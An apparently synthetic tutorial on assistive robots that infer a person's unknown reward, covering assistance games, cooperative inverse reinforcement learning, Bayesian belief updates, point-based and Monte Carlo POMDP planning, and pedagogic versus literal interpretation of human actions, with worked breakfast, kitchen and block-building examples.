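# Belief tracking and policy learning for robots that assist people whose rewards are unknown

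## Helping a person whose reward is unknown

An assistive robot helps a person who shares its surroundings, for example by carrying, cooking, driving or building alongside her, and it succeeds to the extent that she gets what she wants. Engineers describe what she wants with a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and the actions the two of them take in it. They seldom know this function in full, and guessing it is risky even for simple machines. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite the textbook example of a vacuum cleaner that earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best plan is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again. They propose giving the robot one fixed objective, to maximise the person's reward, and having it learn what that reward is from her behaviour.

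Engineers can build a robot that helps a person whose reward is unknown in two ways. In belief tracking, the robot assigns a probability to each reward function the person might have, updates those probabilities each time the person acts, and uses them to plan its own actions. In policy learning, engineers train a neural network in simulation with many artificial people who have different reward functions, until the network maps the observations so far directly to an action.

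### Tea or coffee

*Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, a senior thesis (Chan, 2017), gives an example in which a person wants one drink each morning, either tea or coffee. The drink she likes gives her a reward of 1, and the other gives her 0. She is equally likely to prefer either one, but at first she doesn't know which she likes and can find out only by tasting. Before she wakes, the robot can make tea, make coffee, or make nothing, in which case she makes a drink herself and 0.1 is subtracted from the reward. The robot sees which drink she makes but never sees how much she enjoys it.

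A robot could wait one morning, note which drink the person makes, and serve that drink every day afterward. Her first choice is random, so the robot is equally likely to settle on the drink she likes or the one she doesn't, for an average reward of 0.5 a day. She would do better with a robot that does nothing, because she learns which drink she prefers by tasting either one on the first morning. From then on she makes the right drink herself, for a reward of 0.9 a day after subtracting 0.1 for the effort.

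The best robot makes a random drink on the first morning so that she can taste it. On the second morning it makes nothing and watches her choose. She now knows which drink she prefers, so the robot can learn her preference from her choice. From the third morning on, it serves that drink, and she gets the full 1 point with no effort. Chan's figures are long-run daily rates, whereas the totals below include the opening days and cover the fifteen mornings he uses in his experiments.

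| Robot | Day 1 | Day 2 | Each later day | Total over 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies her first drink | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Stays out | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 13.0 |
| Lets her taste, watches, then serves | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 14.4 |

The copying robot treats the person's first drink as a considered choice, but she picked it at random, so it carries no information about what she likes. If she had known her preference from the start, copying her first drink would have been the best possible policy. The right action therefore depends on an assumption about how the person chooses, as well as on what the robot has seen her do.

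### The terms

The *reward parameters* θ are the numbers or goal that determine the person's reward function, and the robot cannot observe them. In the breakfast problem, θ is a single bit, 1 for tea and 0 for coffee. In other problems it might be a vector of weights or the blueprint of a house. The *prior* is the probability distribution over θ that the designer assumes before any interaction, which here gives tea and coffee a probability of one half each. The *human model* is the assumed rule for how a person with a given θ chooses her actions. The *history* is everything the robot has observed and done so far. The robot's *belief*, or posterior, is the probability distribution over whatever it cannot observe, given that history.

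A partially observable Markov decision process, or *POMDP*, is the standard model of acting over time when part of the situation is hidden. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2011) uses the example of a doctor treating a patient. The disease is the hidden state, and the symptoms and test results are observations. The doctor must weigh treatments against further tests, which cost money and don't treat the disease but improve the next decision. A POMDP consists of states, actions, observations, the probabilities that link them, a reward for each step, and usually a prior over the initial state. The task is to find a policy, a rule that maps the history of actions and observations to the next action, with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over time. In problems without a fixed end, the return usually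 includes a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay.

Making a drink for the person to taste is much like the doctor's test. It yields little reward by itself, and most of its value comes from what the robot can do afterwards.

### From two players to one

The breakfast problem has two decision-makers, so its general form is a game. An *assistance game* consists of world states $s$, a set of actions for the human and another for the robot, a rule $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ for how the world changes, a set of possible values of θ, a shared reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, and a prior over the initial state and θ. In the standard version, due to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person observes θ at the start and the robot does not. Both then act at every step, and both aim to maximize the same total reward. In the variant developed in *The Assistive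 Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), neither observes θ at the start.

The game is difficult even though the players share interests, because each player's best behaviour depends on the other's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, for a reward of 1.04. A robot that expects this behaviour, and that began with all values of θ equally likely, concludes only that θ is above one half. It makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead made one of each, she would give up 0.04, but the robot would infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore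 does better by signalling her near-indifference. But once people signal this way, only those with a marked preference still make two paperclips, so the robot should revise how it interprets that choice, which may change how she should signal.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that the way the robot updates its belief after the person acts depends on her entire policy, including what she would have done with other values of θ, because that policy determines how likely her action was under each value.

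Hadfield-Menell and colleagues solve for both players at once by imagining a coordinator who sees only what both players see and gives the person a rule for turning her θ into an action. The resulting POMDP has a modest number of hidden states, one for each pair of world state and θ. But with five human actions and twenty possible goals, the coordinator must choose among 5^20 rules, about 95 trillion, at every step. The solution also assumes that the person and robot agreed on a joint plan beforehand, and Chan thinks it unrealistic to model people as coordinating optimally with an optimal robot.

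The usual way out is to fix the human model. The designer writes down a policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$, which gives the probability that a person with parameters θ takes action $a^H$ in state $s$, and holds it constant while looking for the robot's best response. The person then stops being a player. She becomes a part of the environment that happens to behave differently for different values of θ, much as a patient's body behaves differently under different diseases. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, call the result an *assistance POMDP*, and credit the proof that solving it is the same as finding the best response to Shah and colleagues' *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). Its parts are these:

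- The state is the pair $(s, \theta)$. The robot sees $s$; θ stays out of sight and never changes.
- The actions are the robot's own, $a^R$.
- After each step the robot observes the person's action and the new world state, which occur with probability $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$.
- The reward for a step is the person's reward, averaged over what she might do: $\sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$.
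- The initial state and θ come from the prior.

Treating the game as a POMDP loses nothing from the robot's point of view. Chan proves a version of this result in his thesis. The robot receives the same observations in the game as in the POMDP, so any policy that can run in one can run in the other. The person follows the same rule in both, so a given robot policy produces each sequence of states and rewards with the same probability. Every policy therefore earns the same expected return in both, and the best policy in one is also the best in the other.

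Chan's version also lets the person have a memory, such as a record of which drinks she has tasted. The hidden state then includes this memory as well as θ. *More Than Irrational* (2025) similarly models people whose reasoning has limits. Its hidden state contains θ and the person's current cognitive state, and the robot must keep a belief over both. The reduction still holds, though the hidden part of the problem can become very large.

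A model of the person that is fixed in advance can miss how she adapts to the robot. The office-supplies worker makes one of each in order to be understood, and a fixed model includes such behaviour only if the designer put it there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main objection to the earlier framework of Fern and colleagues is that it treats the person as part of the environment and so leaves out her incentive to teach. The objection is fair if the framework is taken as an account of how people and robots ought to cooperate, but it matters less to a designer who has to build a robot for people as they already behave.

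### One update, with numbers

Now suppose the person has always known what she likes, and makes her preferred drink on 80% of mornings. On the rest she makes the other drink, out of distraction or for a change. The robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that she prefers tea, and on the first morning she makes tea.

Bayes' rule says to multiply the probability of each value of θ by the probability of the observed action under that value, and then to rescale so that the results sum to one:

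$$b'(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')\,\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta')}$$

The products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for tea and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for coffee. They sum to 0.50, so the new belief in tea is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. If she makes tea again the next morning, the products are 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the belief rises to 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.94.

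The transition rule $T$ and the robot's own policy are the same for every θ, so they cancel out of the formula. All the evidence about θ therefore comes through the human model. If the 80% were 50%, the same two cups of tea would leave the belief at 0.5. The copying robot at the first breakfast table did not take this into account.

The arithmetic looks simpler in odds. Each cup of tea multiplies the odds on tea by four, and each cup of coffee divides them by four. After t teas and c coffees, in any order, the odds are 4^(t − c). Tea, coffee, tea therefore leaves the robot with the same belief as a single cup of tea.

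### Why the belief is enough

After fourteen cups there are 16,384 possible sequences of tea and coffee, and a policy over histories could prescribe a different action for each. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that history-dependent policies can grow exponentially with the length of the problem. There are only fifteen possible beliefs after fourteen cups, and the robot can discard the histories and keep only its belief without reducing its expected return.

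Suppose the person with the 80% habit has breakfast with the robot from Monday to Friday, under the same rewards as before. On a morning when the robot leaves the drink to her, she earns 0.7 on average, which is 0.8 for the chance that she makes the drink she likes minus 0.1 for making it. On a morning when the robot serves the likelier drink, her expected reward equals the probability the robot assigns to that drink, and the robot learns nothing because she makes no choice. Working backwards from Friday gives the best plan. The last two columns show the expected reward from each morning to the end of the week, assuming the robot acts optimally on later mornings.

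| Morning | Cups she has made so far | Belief in the likelier drink | Robot serves today | Robot leaves it to her today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | none | 0.50 | 3.66 | **4.06** |
| Tuesday | one | 0.80 | 3.26 | **3.36** |
| Wednesday | two alike | 0.94 | **2.82** | 2.58 |
| Wednesday | one of each | 0.50 | 2.00 | **2.30** |
| Thursday | two of one, one of the other | 0.80 | **1.60** | 1.56 |

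The robot should watch on Monday and Tuesday, then serve from Wednesday if the person chose the same drink both days. If not, it should watch once more and serve from Thursday. This plan earns 4.06 over the week, compared with 3.5 for never serving and 3.9 for copying Monday's drink from Tuesday on. Watching on Tuesday earns 0.7 that day, compared with 0.8 for serving, but it gives the robot a second observation.

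The table does not show whether tea came before coffee. A policy over histories could treat the two mixed orders differently on Wednesday, serving after one and waiting after the other. But the prospects are identical after both orders, so if either action is better, it is better after both, and the policy might as well use it for both.

The general proof runs along the same lines. Let $V_n(h)$ be the best expected return with $n$ steps left after history $h$. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the future into the next step and everything after it:

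$$V_n(h) = \max_{a} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}[R \mid h, a] + \gamma \sum_{o} P(o \mid h, a)\, V_{n-1}(h, a, o) \Big\}$$

With no steps left, every history has value zero. Suppose that with $n-1$ steps left the value depends only on the visible state and the belief. With $n$ steps left, the expected reward and the probability of the next observation are both averages over θ, weighted by the present belief, and the next belief is the Bayes update of the present one. So two histories that end in the same visible state with the same belief give the robot the same maximisation problem, and they have the same value and the same best action. By induction this holds for any number of steps. Some policy over beliefs therefore does as well as the best policy over histories. No policy over beliefs can do better, because each one is also a policy over histories that computes the belief from the history and then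 acts on it. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives a compact version of the same argument.

A *sufficient statistic* is a summary of the history that keeps everything needed to choose the best action. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) gives two conditions that together guarantee this for any summary the robot can update step by step. The summary must determine the expected reward of each action and the probabilities of its own next value. The belief meets both conditions. In the breakfast week, so does the number of teas minus the number of coffees, and a robot that stored this count would not need to handle probabilities. A short memory is generally not sufficient. For example, a robot that remembers only yesterday's cup cannot distinguish tea after tea from tea after coffee, and the table prescribes different actions for the two.

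The belief must also cover everything hidden that affects the future. A belief about θ alone is not sufficient if the person has a memory that the robot cannot see. Hauskrecht mentions models in which observations or actions take effect after a delay, where a belief about the current state of the process is also insufficient.

The policy with the highest expected return under the given prior and human model is the *Bayes-optimal policy*, a name that *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) traces to Duff's work of 2002. It is optimal relative to what the robot could know. A robot that could read θ directly would earn 5 in the breakfast week, compared with 4.06 for the Bayes-optimal policy. The policy is also optimal only on average, over people drawn from the prior who behave as the human model assumes. A person who prefers coffee but absent-mindedly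 makes tea on Monday and Tuesday will get tea for the rest of the week, even though the robot is following the Bayes-optimal policy.

Belief tracking and policy learning are both meant to produce this policy. A belief tracker computes the sufficient statistic and searches for the best action given that statistic. A network receives the history, or a summary of it, and is trained towards the behaviour with the highest expected return. If training succeeds completely, the two robots get the same expected return. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, Chan describes his trained network as tracking the state implicitly.

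### What each approach needs

To track beliefs by Bayes' rule, a robot needs a likelihood function that gives the probability of any human action for any θ in any state, and a prior it can multiply by that likelihood. To look ahead, it also needs a model of how the world responds to actions. Planning takes time, much of which may fall between actions during the interaction. Some planners, including the one that Chan compares with trained networks, use a simulator instead of an explicit likelihood.

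Policy learning needs a simulator of the person. The simulator only has to produce actions with the right frequencies, which is often easier than calculating their probabilities, for instance when the human model is a large program. Similarly, the prior only has to supply samples. Training is the slow part, but it happens before the robot meets anyone, and choosing an action afterwards takes one pass through the network.

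A robot trained on simulated people has a model of the system in its simulator, so the label "model-free", which people often give this approach because the network computes no posterior, can mislead. Sinha and Mahajan point out that a belief depends on the model of the system, so a learner without a model cannot compute one. The assumption that the person follows her preference 80% of the time is a factor in Bayes' rule in the belief tracker, and it shapes the trained network through the behaviour of thousands of simulated breakfasters. The training program draws a θ for each of them, uses it to generate her choices and to score the robot's, and does not give it to the network as input.

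## Computing a posterior and planning with it

A belief tracker stores its uncertainty as probabilities that an engineer can read. If the robot in the breakfast week serves tea on Wednesday, the engineer can look up its belief, find 0.94, and trace it to two cups of tea, an even prior and the assumption that the person follows her preference on 80% of mornings. If 80% seems too high, the engineer can change it to 70% and recompute both the belief and the plan without new data or training.

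Planning on the belief also gives the correct value of information. Suppose the breakfast robot can ask the person which drink she prefers, and she answers truthfully. A robot that knows the answer on Monday earns 5 over the week, compared with 4.06 for the best plan without asking, so asking at once is better than never asking if the question's burden on her is less than 0.94. By Wednesday, the answer is worth only 0.18 if she has made two matching cups, because the robot is already fairly sure, but 0.70 if she has made one of each. The designer doesn't have to write a rule for when to ask, or add a curiosity bonus and guess its size.

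Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, give another argument for reasoning explicitly about the person. A robot with a model of her and of the world can work out how to help in situations its developer did not anticipate, which a hand-written assistant cannot do. Fern and colleagues concede that simpler, purpose-built programs could handle the particular tasks they test.

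All of this assumes the robot can do the computation. Updating the belief takes little computation when θ has few values, since it requires only one multiplication per value and a rescaling. Finding the best plan is much harder than updating the belief.

### Hidden goals

Fern and colleagues model assistance as a *hidden-goal MDP*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a POMDP in which the decision-maker sees the whole state. At the start of each episode the person picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and keeps it until the end. She and the robot then take turns, and the robot may pass. The robot sees the world and her actions but not the goal. The human model is fixed and need not make her behave sensibly.

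In one of their examples, a person walks through a grid of rooms to fetch something, and the robot opens doors to save her effort. If the robot knew where she was going, it would face an ordinary MDP. With ten possible destinations, there are ten such MDPs over the same rooms, and the robot doesn't know which one it is in.

Fern and colleagues prove that this problem is *PSPACE-complete*, even when every action has a predictable effect on the world. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and nobody has a fast algorithm for any of them. General POMDPs over a limited number of steps are also PSPACE-complete, so the worst case is no easier here, even though only the goal is hidden, it never changes, and everything the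 person does may be evidence about it.

The proof turns the problem of deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true into an assistance problem. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) gave an earlier version of it in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*. For example, the formula "for every $x_1$ there is an $x_2$ such that ($x_1$ or $x_2$) and (not $x_1$ or not $x_2$)" is true, because setting $x_2$ to the opposite of $x_1$ satisfies both clauses. With many variables, and "for every" alternating with "there is", deciding whether such a formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

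In the corresponding assistance problem, the person secretly picks one clause as her goal, each with equal probability. She and the robot then set the variables in order. She sets the "for every" variables by tossing a coin, and the robot sets the "there is" variables. At the end, the robot earns 1 if her clause is true and 0 otherwise. Any clause might be hers, so the robot averages 1 only if it makes every clause true after every sequence of tosses, which is possible exactly when the formula is true. In the small example, a robot that sets $x_2$ opposite to her toss averages 1, while one that always makes $x_2$ true averages 0.75 because it fails whenever she has picked "not $x_1$ or not $x_2$" and tossed $x_1$ true.

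The robot can see from the world state whether her clause is true yet, but this doesn't help. While the clause is false, the robot learns only that her clause is among those not yet satisfied, which it had to satisfy anyway.

A fast method for finding the best assistant would therefore give a fast way to solve these puzzles. The worst-case difficulty is inherent in the problem, so training a network doesn't avoid it either.

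Fern and colleagues call the hard cases pathological. The person in the proof tosses coins, and the robot learns nothing useful about her goal from her behaviour until it is too late, whereas someone who wants a book from the study usually walks towards the study. They therefore also examine a restricted problem in which the robot offers a helpful action before each of her moves, and she accepts it if it suits her goal and otherwise ignores it without penalty. This version is still PSPACE-complete when the environment is random, but a short-sighted rule provably performs almost as well as an assistant that knows the goal.

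Fern and Tadepalli also acknowledge that the person in their model takes no account of the assistant, which may be unrealistic.

### A coordinator with too many instructions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the standard assistance game, in which the person knows θ and plans with the robot in mind, *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL). Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour by assuming that she acts well, or nearly well, as if nobody were learning from her.

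The imaginary coordinator that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use to solve the game has few hidden states to track, because θ is the only private information. In a general team problem, each player may have a long history of private observations, all of which the coordinator must treat as hidden. CIRL therefore has an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's policy depends only on the world state and the robot's belief, and the person's policy depends only on those and θ.

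The difficulty is in the coordinator's actions. The coordinator can't see θ, so each instruction to the person has to cover every value of θ, such as "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". Formally, the instruction is a decision rule $\delta$ that assigns a human action to each value of θ.

Suppose she has 5 actions and θ has 4 values. The rule can name any of 5 actions for the first value, any of 5 for the next, and so on, which makes $5^4 = 625$ rules. The coordinator pairs each rule with one of the robot's actions, so if the robot also has 5, there are 3,125 combinations to consider at every step. In general the number is

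$$|\mathcal{A}^H|^{|\Theta|} \cdot |\mathcal{A}^R|$$

where $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^R$ are the two sets of actions and $|\Theta|$ is the number of values of θ. A sixth robot action would add 625 combinations. A fifth value of θ would multiply the total by five.

### Letting her choose for herself

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove the exponential factor. They can do this because the only thing the person could be uncertain about is the robot's plan, and the planner has access to that plan during planning.

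Their method builds on *value iteration*, which constructs plans backwards from the last step. A conditional plan σ consists of a robot action $a^R$ to take now and a function $v$ that gives the plan to follow after each action the person might take. For example, the robot might make meat now, then make bread if she made bread or tomatoes if she made tomatoes. For each plan, the algorithm stores an *α-vector*, which lists the plan's expected return for every combination of state and θ. The plan's value at a belief is the average of these returns, weighted by the belief. In the breakfast week, the plan "serve tea every day" is worth 5 if she prefers tea and 0 if she prefers coffee, so it is worth 4 when the robot's belief that she prefers tea is 0.8.

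Now fix the robot's plan and ask what the person should do. If her parameters are θ and she takes action $a^H$, the return is

$$Q_\theta(a^H) = R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s', \theta)$$

Everything on the right is available, because the algorithm has already computed the α-vectors of the later plans. The coordinator wants the rule δ that maximizes the average of these returns over its belief. But each term in that average involves only the action that δ names for one value of θ, so the best rule comes from choosing the best action for each value separately:

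$$\max_{\delta} \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, Q_\theta(\delta(\theta)) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, \max_{a^H} Q_\theta(a^H)$$

With 5 actions and 4 values of θ, the algorithm computes the right-hand side from 20 values of $Q$, without listing the 625 rules. The update stores $\max_{a^H} Q_\theta(a^H)$ as the plan's α-vector entry and searches only over what the robot does. Malik and colleagues prove that this loses no value and reduces the computation in each step of value iteration by a factor of $|\mathcal{A}^H|^{|\Theta|}$.

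They also replace the maximum with an average over a noisy choice rule, so the person need not be perfectly rational. For instance, she might choose each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q_\theta(a^H))$, where a larger β means fewer mistakes. This *Boltzmann-rational* person still anticipates how the robot will respond, unlike the fixed human model of an assistance POMDP.

Malik and colleagues test the update in a kitchen where a person wants one of several recipes but can't tell the robot which. At each step, she and the robot each prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing, and they earn a reward of 1 if they complete her recipe. With two ingredients, she has three actions, so the number of decision rules is 3 raised to the number of recipes.

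| Recipes | Decision rules for her | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 27 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 81 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | 729 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

Adding ingredients slows both methods more than adding recipes does. With three ingredients, the standard update found no solution in two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. Both methods slow down because a plan must specify how to continue after each of her possible actions. If both players have 5 actions, there are 5 plans for the last step, 15,625 for the last two and more than $10^{21}$ for the last three, before the algorithm discards the useless ones. The modified update removes the exponent in θ but does not reduce this growth, so larger problems need approximate methods.

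### Planning at a sample of beliefs

Exact value iteration keeps every plan that is best at some belief, including beliefs the robot will never hold. In the week-long breakfast example, the odds on tea are always a power of four, and only nine beliefs can arise by Friday morning. Malik and colleagues take *point-based value iteration* (PBVI) from Pineau and colleagues (2003). PBVI plans only for a sample of the beliefs that can arise.

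The algorithm starts with a set of beliefs that contains only the prior, and works backwards from the last step. At each belief in the set, and for each robot action, it considers every response the person might make. For each response, it picks the plan already made for the next step that does best at the resulting belief. The robot action and the plans picked for each response form one candidate plan. The algorithm keeps the best candidate for each belief, along with its α-vector, so it never holds more plans than beliefs.

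After working back to the first step, the algorithm adds to its set of beliefs. From each belief, it tries each robot action, samples a hidden state and a human response, and computes the new belief by Bayes' rule. It adds the new belief farthest from those already in the set, then repeats the backward pass until the value at the prior reaches a target or time runs out. A few well-spread beliefs can be enough to plan well, because an α-vector gives a plan's value at every belief. A plan made for a belief of 0.8 also has a value at 0.75, where it may be nearly as good as the best plan.

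Malik and colleagues prove an error bound for their version. If $\epsilon_B$ is the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest one in the set, the error is at most

$$\frac{(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\epsilon_B}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The bound shows that the method converges as the set becomes denser, but it guarantees little for a sparse set. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.95 and a largest gap of 0.1, it allows an error of 40, although the highest possible return is 20.

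In practice the method does much better than that. Given an hour, PBVI with the modified update reached the maximum value of 0.9025 in kitchens with up to seven ingredients. With the standard update, it reached that value with three and four ingredients, but with five it found a plan with a value of 0. With four recipes, the modified update reached 0.68 and the standard update reached 0.45.

### Searching a tree with particles

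POMCP, which Malik and colleagues credit to Silver and Veness (2010), searches forward from the present situation each time the robot has to act, instead of planning in advance for beliefs the robot might hold later. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and spends more simulations on the promising ones. It represents the belief by a collection of *particles*, each a complete guess at the hidden state, including θ. If θ is tea in 800 of 1,000 particles, the belief in tea is 0.8.

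The search tree has a node for each history that the simulations have reached. One simulation runs as follows:

1. Draw a particle from the current belief and treat its θ as the truth for this simulation.
2. At each history $h$ in the tree, choose the robot action $a$ with the highest score $V(ha) + c\sqrt{\log N(h) / N(ha)}$. Here $V(ha)$ is the average return from that action so far, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ sets how strongly the search favours actions it has seldom tried.
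3. Have the simulator produce the person's response and the next world state, and move to the matching history.
4. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add it and play randomly to the end for a rough estimate of what follows.
5. Pass the return back up the path, updating the counts and averages, and leave a copy of the simulated state at each history along the way.

When the time is up, the robot takes the action with the highest average return. After the person responds, the particles stored at the matching history become the new belief.

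Suppose 1,000 simulations of the robot leaving breakfast to her start from 500 tea-lovers and 500 coffee-lovers. About 400 of the tea-lovers make tea, and so do about 100 of the coffee-lovers. The history "she made tea" then holds about 500 particles, and she is a tea-lover in about 80% of them. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, but the algorithm needs only a simulator and never evaluates a likelihood. The drawback is that rare behaviour leaves few particles for estimating the posterior. If the model gives her action a probability of one in a thousand, on average one particle in a thousand survives.

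POMCP can handle a huge number of states because it only samples them, but it has to try every action at every history it explores. This makes it a poor fit for the coordinator's POMDP, which has 3,125 actions. Malik and colleagues' version branches only on the robot's 5 actions. At each history, it keeps a running estimate of how good each human action is for each θ. It uses these estimates to simulate the person, so its model of her improves during the search. In a kitchen with four recipes and four ingredients, this version reached an average value of 0.63 after 30,000 samples, compared with 0.43 for ordinary POMCP. In kitchens with six and seven ingredients, it was the only one of the three methods they tried that solved the problem within 30,000 samples.

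### When she acts in order to be understood

To interpret an action, the robot needs the probability of that action under every θ. With a fixed human model, the robot has a table of these probabilities before the interaction starts. But a person who is teaching the robot chooses her action according to how the robot will interpret it, so her policy and the robot's update depend on each other.

In one example from Malik and colleagues' kitchen, a person wants either a sandwich, which takes two units of bread and one of meat, or soup, which takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The robot begins with meat. If she ignored the robot's uncertainty, she might make bread in either case, and the robot still wouldn't know which dish she wanted. In the optimal solution, she makes tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing makes no progress on the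 sandwich, and it signals one only because she would have made tomatoes if she had wanted soup.

Researchers call her behaviour *pedagogic* when she chooses actions partly for what they convey. A *pragmatic* robot takes this into account when it interprets her actions, whereas a *literal* robot assumes she ignores what they convey. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, calls a pair of policies a pedagogic equilibrium when each is the best response to the other.

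In the office-supplies game of paperclips and staples, a person makes two items and a literal robot responds by making more. Depending on which two she makes, the final total is 92 paperclips, 92 staples or 51 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, so 51 of each is worth 51 whatever θ is. That beats 92 paperclips when θ is below 51/92, about 0.55, and beats 92 staples when θ is above 41/92, about 0.45. Between those limits she should make one of each. A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

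The robot should now revise its interpretation. Two paperclips used to indicate that θ was above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and now they indicate that it is above 0.55, with an average of about 0.78. The robot's best response is still 90 paperclips, and its other responses don't change either, so she has no reason to adjust again and the mutual adaptation stops after one round. Averaged over all values of θ, her teaching raises the total only slightly, from 69 to about 69.3.

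Teaching can matter far more when θ has several parts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a person who steers a robot around a grid before the robot has to act alone from a random starting point. A person who pursues reward drives to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns about little else. A teaching demonstration visits every area of high reward. Over 500 random reward functions, teaching cut the robot's regret (the reward it lost by not knowing θ) from 11.3 to 0.2 when the reward had three features, and from 16.1 to 4.3 when it had ten. The simulated teacher knew exactly which inference algorithm the robot used, which real people rarely will.

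Malik and colleagues paired simulated people and robots that held different assumptions about each other, in a kitchen with four recipes. When the person taught, pairs made the right dish more than 90% of the time, even if she was noisy. When she didn't teach, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and about 40% if she was noisy. The robot's assumption about her mattered much less than her behaviour. Robots that expected teaching succeeded about 77% of the time on average, compared with 76% for robots that expected a rational person who ignored them.

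It is less clear whether real people teach this way. Malik and colleagues ran a pilot, which they call very preliminary, with 12 participants, mostly from technical backgrounds. Each cooked with a pragmatic robot and a literal one, and knew which was programmed to interpret their actions as teaching. The pragmatic robot did significantly better only with five recipes, the hardest setting, although 10 of the 12 participants preferred it. Many said they acted the same way with both robots, and one said she picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. This suggests that some people teach without needing a reason to, but the participants had been told about teaching beforehand.

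### One round of anticipation

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026) identifies games in which the circular reasoning ends after one round and the first informative action fully reveals θ. In its example, a person and a robot build one of two four-block shapes. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player places one more. The "wide" shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the "tall" shape needs one at the side and one on top. A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1.

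Someone who wants the wide shape and ignores the robot always places her block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can start with either position, and does each half the time. If the literal robot starts with a belief $b$ in the wide shape and sees a block at the side, its belief rises to

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

and no higher, however rational it assumes her to be. With $b = 0.2$ this is one third, so the robot places its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she places her block on top instead, the robot puts its own at the side and again completes the tall shape. Someone who wants the wide shape has no move that will get it built. The paper calls such a robot *incorrigible*, meaning that she can't correct it.

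The proposed method builds a short hierarchy of imagined players. It starts from a person who works as if alone and a literal robot that responds to her with some random error. Next comes a person who anticipates that robot, and last the pragmatic robot that actually acts, which interprets her as this anticipating person. With $b = 0.2$ and the level of robot error that the paper uses in its plots, the anticipating person expects these rewards:

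| She wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | **0.68** | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | **1.76** |

Her best action now differs between the two shapes, so a pragmatic robot that expects her to choose the best action can treat a block at the side as proof that she wants the wide shape. This works only because the imagined robot makes errors. If it always took its best action, it would build the tall shape whatever she did, both entries in each row would be equal, and the pragmatic robot could learn nothing from either action about which shape she wants.

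The method's running time grows with $|\Theta| \cdot |\mathcal{A}^H| \cdot |\mathcal{A}^R|$, which is 100 for 4 values of θ and 5 actions each for the person and the robot. The paper proves that the resulting policies are optimal when two conditions hold. Each θ must have its own best actions that no other θ shares, and choosing one of them must not reduce the reward below what it would be if the robot already knew θ. The procedure checks both conditions and reports failure if either is false. The first condition requires at least as many human actions as values of θ, so 5 actions cannot separate 20 goals in one step. The office-supplies game also fails, because a nearly indifferent person gives up some reward to signal. The paper leaves to future work cases in which an action only narrows down the goal, and it tests the method only in the simulated block task.

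But the pragmatic robot can do worse than the literal one if she isn't teaching. Suppose again that one person in five wants the wide shape, but that everyone builds as if alone. The literal robot always completes the tall shape and is wrong 20% of the time. The pragmatic robot is wrong whenever someone who wants the tall shape starts at the side, which happens 40% of the time. According to the paper, the pragmatic robot still leaves her more control over the outcome because it responds more to what she does, whether or not its model of her is accurate. If it builds the wrong shape, she can place her first block differently next time, but nothing she does will get the wide shape from the literal robot.

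## Simplified belief tracking for robots that act in real time

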